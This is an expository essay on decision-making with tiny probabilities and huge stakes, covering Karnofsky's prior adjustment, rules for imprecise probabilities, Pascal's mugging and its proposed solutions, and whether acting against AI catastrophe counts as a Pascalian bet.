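### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

A mean is only as good as the credences that go into it, and people who know little often give high ones. titotal imagines asking Ed, a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent, some 700 times lower.

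Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction for unreliable estimates in 2011. He was thinking of calculations that made some charities look astonishingly effective. In his view, people should start from a prior, which is what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and should move away from it only as far as the estimate is reliable. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

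(s² × m + t² × x) / (s² + t²).

Here m is the middle of the prior, t is the prior's standard deviation, x is the new estimate and s is the typical size of its error. The noisier the estimate, the more weight the prior gets.

Suppose job-training programmes raise people's yearly earnings by $500 on average, with a spread of $500. A small study of a new programme finds a gain of $4,500, with a typical error of $1,000. The prior gets four fifths of the weight and the study one fifth, so the adjusted estimate is 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $4,500 = $1,300. If a larger study with a typical error of $250 had found the same gain, the weights would be reversed and the adjusted estimate would be $3,700.

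For small probabilities, it makes more sense to work in powers of ten. Suppose a forecaster argues for a 10 percent risk of AI catastrophe, or 10⁻¹, and such arguments are typically wrong by two powers of ten. Someone whose prior is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, with a spread of one power of ten, gets an adjusted exponent of

(4 × (−6) + 1 × (−1)) / (4 + 1) = −5,

or a risk of 0.001 percent. Someone whose prior is 1 percent, with the same spread, gets an exponent of −1.8, or a risk of about 1.6 percent. They heard the same argument and agreed about how reliable it was, but one ends up far below the 0.03 percent threshold and the other far above it. (On this scale, the formula gives the middle of a person's revised credences. Their mean is higher, about 0.008 percent in the first case, but this doesn't change either decision.)

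The choice of prior therefore determines the conclusion, and the data don't settle which prior to use. Alexander's comparison of AI with earlier inventions would give a prior close to zero, while the comparison with the arrival of a more intelligent species would give one close to 100 percent. The lack of a reference class makes choosing a prior as hard as estimating the risk itself.

How firmly people hold their prior also matters. If the person who started at one in a million had a prior with a spread of three powers of ten instead of one, the same argument would take them to about 0.3 percent. So their estimate stays very low only if they were already confident that the risk is tiny, and they need grounds for that confidence. Nobody can reliably measure the noise in the estimates either. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of about 48, but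 errors that the experts all share would not show up in that spread.

A forecaster may also already have accounted for the prior. If an expert began with the safe record of past inventions and reached 10 percent after years of study, adjusting that figure towards the same record would count the record twice. Karnofsky's adjustment suits Ed's guess about Yellowstone, or a risk that someone calculated from one ingenious argument, better than a judgement that already includes the reasons for doubt.

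### Deciding with a range

Some people won't commit to any way of dividing their credence. They may think the evidence supports only an imprecise probability, such as a range from 0.01 to 10 percent, and that no number within the range is better than another.

There is some sense in using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Imagine one box with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on a draw from the first box, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second box can explain this preference, because anyone who thinks red is less likely there than in the first box should think black is more likely. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg made this case famous in 1961, and it has led decision theorists to propose rules for making choices with a range of probabilities.

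Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule in 1989. The rule is to calculate each option's expected value under the least favourable probability in the range, then choose the option with the highest result. Without the $100 billion measure, the worst expected loss is 10 percent of $3.3 quadrillion, or $330 trillion. With the measure, it is $297.1 trillion, including the cost, so the rule recommends the measure.

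Unlike maximin, this rule counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit, even if the precaution might fail. But it can favor doing nothing if the precaution might backfire. For example, if a precaution might cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a hundredth, its worst expected loss is $333.4 trillion, compared with $330 trillion for doing nothing.

A second rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best. For a measure like this one, that amounts to choosing a probability within the range. If a government gives the worst case a weight of one half, it should act as if the risk were about 5 percent. Any weight above about 0.2 percent justifies the $100 billion measure.

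The most cautious rule about changing course is to act only if acting is the better choice at every probability in the range. Truman Bewley, another economist, defended a version of this rule in 1986, in which people otherwise keep doing what they are already doing. The measure costs $100 billion. It prevents an expected loss of $33 trillion if the risk is 10 percent, but only $33 billion if the risk is 0.01 percent. Because the measure isn't worth its cost at the lower probability, the government does nothing under Bewley's rule.

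The table compares the rules for measures that each remove a tenth of the risk.

| Rule | $10 billion measure | $100 billion measure | $3 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the range | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| Mix of worst and best | Take it | Take it if the worst case gets more than 0.2% of the weight | Take it if the worst case gets more than 9% of the weight |
| All values must agree | Take it | Don't take it | Don't take it |

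Whoever applies the rules chooses the ends of the range. A campaigner can justify the $3 trillion measure by the worst case by keeping any estimate above 0.9 percent in the range, however few people believe it. An opponent who insists on agreement can block even the $10 billion measure by adding an estimate of one in a million. To use a range honestly, people have to explain why they excluded the numbers outside it, which requires some of the evidence they lacked when they tried to choose a single number.

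Bewley's rule also depends on what counts as the status quo, so supporters and opponents of restriction can each win by getting their preferred status quo accepted. If it is continued AI development, a government can justify a restriction only if restricting is better at every value in the range. If it is a world without superintelligence, a company must meet the same test to justify building it.

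### Acting now and learning first

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which is close to requiring that a measure be worthwhile at every probability in the range. If the range goes down to zero, preventing extinction can't justify any cost, so a measure's other benefits, such as preventing fraud, must justify it. But if the range stops at 0.01 percent, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk can cost up to $33 billion and still be worthwhile at every probability in the range. Many research and testing programmes cost far less than that, although they may also remove much less of the risk.

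For more expensive measures, it may be better to learn more before deciding. Bates thinks funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, instead of preparing for an average risk that may not exist. How long to wait depends on the price of the measure.

Take again the person with a 90 percent credence in a 0.01 percent risk and a 10 percent credence in a 10 percent risk. Suppose a study could reveal which is right. If they buy the $100 billion measure now and the risk turns out to be low, they waste $67 billion. They think this is 90 percent likely, so the study is worth up to about $60 billion to them. But if the risk is high, the measure prevents an expected loss of $33 trillion, and they lose part of that protection by waiting. Waiting for the study therefore makes sense only if the delay loses less than about 2 percent of the protection. Otherwise they should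 buy the measure immediately and stop paying for it if the study finds that the risk is low.

If the measure costs $3 trillion, the person should wait for the study's result unless the delay would remove more than about 80 percent of the protection. At a mean risk of 1 percent, the measure prevents an expected loss of about $3.3 trillion, so it is only just worth its cost. Nearly all the money is wasted if the risk is low, which makes the study worth up to $2.7 trillion.

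Some of the evidence may come too late. The Forecasting Research Institute can check many more of the tournament's predictions in 2030, when it hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction. Experiments on whether people can contain a misbehaving AI system could give results sooner. On Bates's figures, good evidence that containment would probably work would be a stronger sign of low risk than most other findings.

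## Pascal's mugging

Comparing expected losses works well for a house fire, because the cost of rebuilding a house is limited. But a stranger can claim that any amount is at stake, and the same reasoning can then lead people to hand over their money in return for an absurd promise. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in a 2007 blog post of that title.

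### How the mugger gets the wallet

In *Pascal’s mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with twice the 10 livres in it. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the money and asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep a promise. Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is far less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

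The mugger then says he comes from the "Seventh Dimension" and can use magic to give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal's credence that the man has such powers is one in a quadrillion. His credence that the man has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night is one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected value of the promise is

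10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days.

Since the wallet is worth only one day, Pascal expects to gain 99 days. He finds no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

The mugger wins because he names the reward after Pascal has named the probability. Let p be the probability, V the reward and c the value of the wallet. Paying has the higher expected value whenever

V > c/p.

For any probability p above zero, some finite payoff V is large enough to make paying the mugger worthwhile in expectation. If Pascal had put the probability at one in 10¹⁰⁰, the mugger could just as easily have promised 10¹⁰² days of life.

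In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

An obvious reply, that people should give less credence to more complicated claims, fails because of this number. In one common formal version, every extra bit of information in a claim's description halves its probability. But an extra arrow adds very little information and makes the number enormously larger, so the stake can grow much faster than the credence shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about what an AI that reasoned strictly this way would do if someone tried the trick on it as a joke. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than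 pay the five dollars, but he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

### The difference from Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief might bring eternal happiness. If that happiness has infinite value, any chance of it above zero has infinite expected value, so no finite downside of believing can outweigh it.

The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If such a god is possible, atheism also has infinite expected value, and since the infinities are the same size, one can easily argue that they cancel.

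Bostrom's Pascal has heard such criticisms and tells the mugger that he has doubts about infinite values. The mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite", so rejecting infinite values doesn't defeat his argument. With finite stakes, the exact probabilities also matter. Pascal would have refused a promise of a trillion days, because it would have been worth only a ten-thousandth of a day to him. Opposing possibilities cancel only if they are almost perfectly balanced, whereas in the wager any two probabilities above zero are enough.

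### A ceiling on value

Pascal could keep his wallet by setting a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, which decision theorists call bounded utility. Suppose he decides that no number of happy days is worth more than a million times as much as one. The mugger's offer is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁶, or a ten-billionth of a day, however many days he promises. The limit has to be low enough, though, because Pascal would still pay if he set it at 10¹⁸ times the value of one day.

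A ceiling on value may be plausible for one person's happy days, since a life of a quadrillion years might become repetitive. It is harder to accept for other people's lives, because resisting Yudkowsky's mugger this way would require believing that, beyond a certain number, further deaths hardly make things worse.

A ceiling on value also distorts choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) compares two coin tosses. The first brings 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra years are worth almost nothing, and a person could reasonably choose the first toss to avoid a possible extra second of misery.

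How close the world is to the ceiling may also depend on things nobody can change. If happy lives anywhere count towards it, and a distant galaxy was full of them long ago, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty today would have almost no value. A ceiling can also still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was as good as the records show, the world is near the ceiling and helping everyone alive adds almost no value, so it could be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

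### Ignoring tiny chances

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and philosophers including Bradley Monton and Petra Kosonen have examined modern versions. This rule requires a cut-off. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, because he thought no such man worried about it. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

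Pascal keeps his wallet under either cut-off, because his credence in the promise was one in 10 quadrillion. If he had said one in a quadrillion, he would have kept it under Buffon's rule but lost it under Monton's. It is hard to see what fact about the world could show which rule is right.

Monton argues that people should ignore such chances because they live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) grants that this has some force when people gamble with their own lives. He replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots that would fail for one person acting alone can still do good overall when many people take them.

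A more serious problem is that people can divide a large risk into small ones, as a regulator does by judging each AI release separately. If a dam has a 1 percent chance of bursting this year, its chance of bursting on any given day is about 1 in 36,500, which is below Buffon's cut-off. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have raised this objection to the idea that regulators may disregard very small risks.

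The dam's engineers should add up the chances for each day. But no two floods are exactly alike, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes also has to specify which floods count as the same outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that avoids the problem by ranking outcomes from worst to best. It takes a disaster into account if the chance of something at least that bad is above the cut-off. For the dam this chance is 1 percent, so the engineers can't ignore the risk of a flood.

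Even this version gives the cut-off far too much weight. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives would be no better than a chance of creating one happy life if the first were just below the cut-off and the second just above it. The two probabilities might differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

### Less credence for bigger promises

Pascal could also refuse to give a single probability for every promise. He already reasoned this way about money when he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres. In a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, have him announce that his credence in a promise of x happy days is

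1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth the wallet.

The mugger responds by introducing his boss, who claims that 2ˣ other people are silently promising x days each. If Pascal gives them all the same credence, he must multiply the expected gain by 2ˣ. With x = 40, the expected gain is more than 42,000 days. He can discount the story about the boss too, but a larger x makes up for any fixed discount. Pascal could switch to a formula that falls even faster, but he admits that he would choose it only to keep his wallet, and the mugger might have an even stranger story ready.

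The economist Robin Hanson proposed an independent reason for credences to fall. Suppose the lives of N people depend on one person's decision. Very few people can be in such a position, since for everyone who makes the decision there are N who merely depend on it. Before considering any other evidence, people should therefore give a probability of at most about 1 in N to being the one who decides. This is the leverage penalty. If a mugger threatens ten times as many lives, the credence in the threat falls to a tenth, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. (Karnofsky's adjustment also reduces the weight of extravagant claims, but on the ground that they are unreliable.)

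Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the mugger is a "Matrix Lord" who offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people for five dollars. The main difficulty with the leverage penalty is that it makes some claims almost impossible to believe, whatever the evidence. Suppose a mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ people, and a listener's credence in this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The mugger then tears open the sky, which is a trillion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. The listener's credence rises to only 10⁻⁸⁸, so they are still practically certain that he is lying. Yet the expected number of lives saved is now a trillion, so they should pay him anyway.

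The penalty also doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Pascal isn't deciding the fate of a vast number of other people, so he can't argue that he is unlikely to be the one who decides it.

### Muggers who want the opposite

Hiller and Hasan prefer a version of the many-gods reply. In their version, a stranger asks Pascal what might happen if he keeps his wallet. Someone in the alley might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Both this idea and the mugger's are ridiculous, but Pascal had considered only the wild possibilities that favour paying, because those were the ones the mugger had mentioned.

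Let p₁ be the probability that Pascal gets the 10¹⁸ days if he pays, and p₀ the probability that he gets them if he refuses. Paying is worthwhile only if

(p₁ − p₀) × 10¹⁸ > 1.

If the probabilities are equal, the left-hand side is zero and he should keep the wallet, however large the reward.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that they are not equal, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's behaviour counts against him, since someone with unlimited powers would have little need for 10 livres. Suppose only one in a million such beings would use this story to ask strangers for their wallets, but one in 1,000 ordinary people in dark alleys would. Hearing the story should then make Pascal about a thousand times less confident that he has met a being with such powers.

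The weakness of this reply is that it requires the two probabilities to be almost exactly equal. With p₁ at 10⁻¹⁶, they have to agree to within 1 percent, or to within one part in 100 trillion if the mugger promises 10³⁰ days. Yudkowsky had warned that if such possibilities did not cancel exactly, the tiny difference would outweigh every other consideration. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think that either side has the greater expected value. Their stranger concedes that if Pascal did have such a reason, perhaps he should accept the offer.

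This concession makes the reply more convincing because it limits the reply to cases with no evidence either way. Hiller and Hasan don't think people can ignore every small risk. In their example, the greenhouse gases from a needless car journey might make the world slightly worse or, conceivably, slightly better. Harm is more likely than benefit, so the possibilities don't cancel out, and the driver should take the small risk into account.

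### Reckless, timid or going in circles

The leverage penalty and the reply about many muggers both change the probabilities, so neither helps if the odds are known. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises even with known odds.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" presents a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. This seems a good trade. He then offers a ticket for ten times as many years, with a probability 0.1 percent lower than the last, and keeps making offers on the same terms.

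| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,900 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

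A theory of how to value such gambles has to do one of these things:

- **Approve of the whole series.** Beckstead and Thomas call such a theory reckless. For any certain gain, however good, it ranks some tiny chance of an enormous gain higher.
- **Reject one of the trades.** They call this timid. At some point, no increase in the reward is enough to make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Approve of every trade but not of the whole series.** This breaks transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person with such preferences could pay to swap the last ticket for the first one and then start again, losing money on every round.

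Bounded utility and probability cut-offs are both timid. A timid theory might hold, for example, that a plan with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as one with a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people. Beckstead and Thomas argue against this by improving the first plan in small steps. The first step changes the plan so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 out of 100 successes and 999 in the other, which is surely better. The second step changes these figures to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such steps, the plan has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, this plan is better than the original one, and the timid theory is wrong.

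A defender of timidity has to say that at least one of those steps did not improve the plan, even though each step almost certainly saved ten times as many people whenever the plan worked and at worst saved one fewer. That is hard to accept, but recklessness also has implications that are hard to accept.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks it is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and that the same holds for a finite number of lives if the number is large enough.

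He finds this as counterintuitive as anyone does, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

His most ingenious argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and prefers a small certain gain to a tiny chance of a vast one. The donor cares about the total happiness in history but has very little idea how much there was in the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation archaeologists know little about. A small certain gain will lift the total past a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short, which is very unlikely if the donor is uncertain enough.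 A vast gain could lift the total past that level from much further below. With the right kind of uncertainty, the tiny chance of a vast gain therefore makes the total more likely to pass any given level, and even a very weak principle of rational choice then favours it.

But suppose the donor first spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much happiness there had been. Whatever the answer, the donor would again prefer the certain gain. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd to make a choice while knowing that any further information would reverse it. Other philosophers have disputed this kind of argument, and he defends it in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

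The strongest reason to resist is that fanatics face the same problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 units of value if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. There are infinitely many possible prizes, and each adds one unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. A fanatic who follows expected value would therefore rather play than receive any prize the game can give.

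If two separate games have the same rules, neither is better than the other before anyone tosses a coin. But whatever prize the fanatic wins from one, they would rather swap it for a turn at the other, and they know this before they start. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, even one that doesn't calculate expected values, leads to a gamble like this unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. The timid theories they examine avoid the problem.

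Fanatics can object that no casino could pay unlimited prizes. But Wilkinson's argument also relies on an unusual kind of uncertainty, in which extremely good and extremely bad histories are not too improbable. So consistency doesn't favour the fanatic over the timid. Tarsney (2023) reaches a similarly mixed result in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, in their most general form, conflict with three very plausible principles, but that even a weak version of fanaticism requires significantly more contentious principles.

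It may be reasonable to refuse the mugger without a complete decision theory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, since humans managed without it for most of their history. Many people will be more confident that Pascal should keep his wallet than they are of any principle in the dispute. Relying on that confidence is sensible when facing the mugger, but it doesn't show which other long shots to refuse. Examining what is peculiar about the mugger's offer helps answer that question.

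### What makes a case Pascalian

Four features of the mugging make expected-value reasoning go wrong:

1. The probability is minute.
2. Nothing supports the claim except that nobody can exclude it.
3. The person making the claim can raise the stake at will.
4. Rival claims, no less plausible, recommend the opposite.

A tiny probability alone does not make an argument a Pascal's mugging. The chance of dying on a short drive is well under one in a million, but nobody thinks wearing a seat belt means giving in to Pascal's mugger. We can roughly estimate the risk from accident records, the possible loss is limited to the lives in and around the car, and there is no comparable evidence that seat belts kill more people than they save.

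The lack of evidence is the most serious problem because it makes the others worse. Evidence usually concerns a harm of a particular size, so someone who has to provide it can't multiply the stake by a trillion whenever the listener hesitates. Evidence also breaks the tie between opposing claims. The invented threat from a hidden civilisation is Pascalian in every respect, because it has no evidence behind it, it could as easily demand a superintelligent machine as forbid one, and its inventor can put as many other planets at risk as they like.

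A case can also have only some of these features. A danger might be improbable and hard to measure, yet have a known mechanism and a limited number of possible victims. A cut-off on probability alone would treat it like the mugger's promise. It would be better to ask what evidence there is for the danger and whether the same evidence supports any opposite danger, and then compare expected losses in the ordinary way.

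## Whether acting against AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging

Critics often call the case for action on AI a Pascal's mugging, and advocates usually answer that the chance of catastrophe is far too high for that. The two sides may be talking about different probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that a particular action prevents it, or that humanity, if it survives, has an astronomically large future.

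Suppose an action lowers the chance of extinction by d. The number of lives it saves, on average, is

d × (8 billion + qN),

where q is the probability that a vast future follows if humanity survives, and N is the number of people who would live in it. The reduction d can't be larger than the chance of extinction itself, but it can be much smaller. Someone can therefore think that extinction is likely, that they can do almost nothing about it, and that nobody has any idea what q and N are.

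### Is the catastrophe a long shot?

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", has long warned about AI, but he rejects arguments that justify reducing such dangers by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge stake. He is usually willing to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1 percent, but he thinks 10 percent is much too high to ignore. If AI had only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate, he would expect people to find a likelier danger to work on.

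Price gives a similar reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He grants that a rule about small risks of great harm could forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough harm, and that people have to rely on experts to tell them which claims to take seriously. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes its author asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a figure like one in a sextillion and argued that the size of the future made up for it. The author's own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

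All these replies rely on claimed probabilities, and a claimed probability can be high without being well supported. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. If Pascal had said 1 percent, his evidence would have been no better, but a much smaller promise would have been enough to persuade him. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody should believe without evidence. Some sceptics who call the AI argument Pascalian object less to acting on small probabilities than to basing costly policy on beliefs unsupported by a record of observations.

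Other critics do think the probability is negligible. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), does not expect current techniques to lead to intelligence, and considers the worry at best a distraction. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* objects that philosophers who dismiss the danger often do not make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a non-negligible risk. The objection is fair, because a claim that the risk is negligible is a forecast and needs justification as much as a high estimate does.

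People easily make up low probabilities too, as a conversation from the early history of the atomic bomb shows. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction seriously, but Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a 10 percent chance of dying of pneumonia.

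Yudkowsky thinks nothing in the physics of the time justified a figure as low as 10 percent, so he does not draw the apparent lesson from the exchange, that small probabilities should be multiplied by large stakes. He also suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said 1 percent, or one in 10,000, or whatever would end the conversation. That may be unfair to Fermi. A chain reaction was possible only if splitting a uranium nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others, and nobody had yet measured whether it did. Fermi and a colleague were about to measure it, which was the right thing to do whether the chance was 10 percent or 50.

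An estimate is more than a guess if there is some reason to believe it besides the fact that nobody can rule out the danger. There is no such reason for the mugger's promise or the hidden civilisation. For AI there is a mechanism, partial evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the judgement of people who have studied the subject. These don't establish 10 percent, or any other figure. But they make it hard to defend a probability as small as the one Pascal gave the mugger, since anyone who did would have to be almost certain that one of the steps in the mechanism is impossible.

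### What one action can change

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the cost-benefit study with Shulman, argues that a high chance of catastrophe doesn't settle whether acting against it is a Pascal's mugging. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he points out how many people's fates depend on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

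You should obviously keep your wallet. The stranger has given you the probability of the disaster, but your decision depends on the probability that paying him would prevent it. The story works as well without God, if an asteroid has an even chance of hitting the Earth and a stranger claims he can deflect it.

The answer depends on who is acting. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 5 percent, and a government programme would remove a tenth of it, or half a percentage point. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme would save

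0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million lives

on average. Now take one researcher whose whole career would lower the risk by one in a billion. That saves 8 lives on average. The researcher and the government face the same danger, but the government's reduction is five million times larger.

Saving 8 lives in expectation is an ordinary result for a career, even if a one-in-a-billion chance sounds Pascalian. David Thorstad's philosophy paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites a GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from malaria. At that rate, the researcher could do as much good by donating $40,000 for bed nets. The career is therefore worthwhile but not obviously the best use of a life, and we can see this without settling the philosophy of tiny probabilities.

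Small contributions can also add up. If 5,000 people carried out the government's programme, each would lower the risk by one in a million on average. If they all stayed at home because one in a million is negligible, they would give up an expected 40 million lives. They would be making the same mistake as the engineers who ignore a dam's risk of bursting because it is tiny on any given day. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that any single donation to a large effort will make only a tiny difference, and that this is an objection only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of succeeding. In that case, adding more people doesn't help, and each of them is in the same position as Pascal when the mugger asks for his wallet.

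Thornley concludes that working on AI safety passes the test. He says that hardly anyone is more than about four introductions away from the presidents and company heads who will make the decisions, so a person can influence them through a chain of acquaintances. This is weak evidence, because nearly everyone is that close to a president, including people who want the opposite policy, and the existence of a chain is little indication of how much influence passes along it.

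People who try to reduce a risk may also increase it. Some safety researchers believe that other safety research makes a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which research does. If a researcher has a two in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in a billion chance of causing one, the net effect is to reduce the risk by one in a billion. But nobody can estimate these chances well enough to know which is larger. A government can find out more easily, because it can test a large programme on a small scale and stop if the results are bad.

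Everyday safety work often guards against very unlikely disasters. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and airliners have a second engine that can get them to a nearby airport. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in a simulator, and before every take-off they brief each other on what to do if an engine stops. The chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash on a given flight is well below one in a million, and skipping one briefing would hardly change it. Yet people admire careful pilots and don't accuse them of falling for a mugging. Astronomers also track asteroids, although the chance that one large enough to wipe out humanity will hit the Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Some people who work on extinction risks therefore propose a cautious rule of thumb that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more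 just by calling it Pascalian.

Pilots and astronomers, however, have records of engine failures and asteroid orbits. A well-grounded probability can justify action even when it is far below one in a million, as when a tracking programme lowers a known risk by one in a billion. But a guess of one in a million might be thousands of times too high. The comparison with aviation shows that a small chance of making a difference is no objection by itself, though it doesn't show that a guess about AI deserves as much trust as an engine's failure rate.

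### A future of quadrillions

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some of the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so some people give it an unfathomably large negative value and conclude that avoiding it should always be everyone's top priority. But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that even a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe would call for drastic policies, perhaps including a halt to AI development, if we counted only the billions of people now alive. They therefore put much effort into arguing that nobody has a method for arriving at that 1 percent.

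In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how the far future can be used in a Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so humanity will survive if the descendant buys the stranger a pint.

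Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the story about the brewery, if the plague is real, a chance of one in a million. Together that is one in a quadrillion. But the stranger has brought academic papers about the future. They suggest that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion people to live. The pint therefore saves

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

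on average. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out from some other cause long before the billion years are over. He puts the chance of that at 99 percent, which reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life. That is still a couple of thousand days of life for £2, so he buys the pint.

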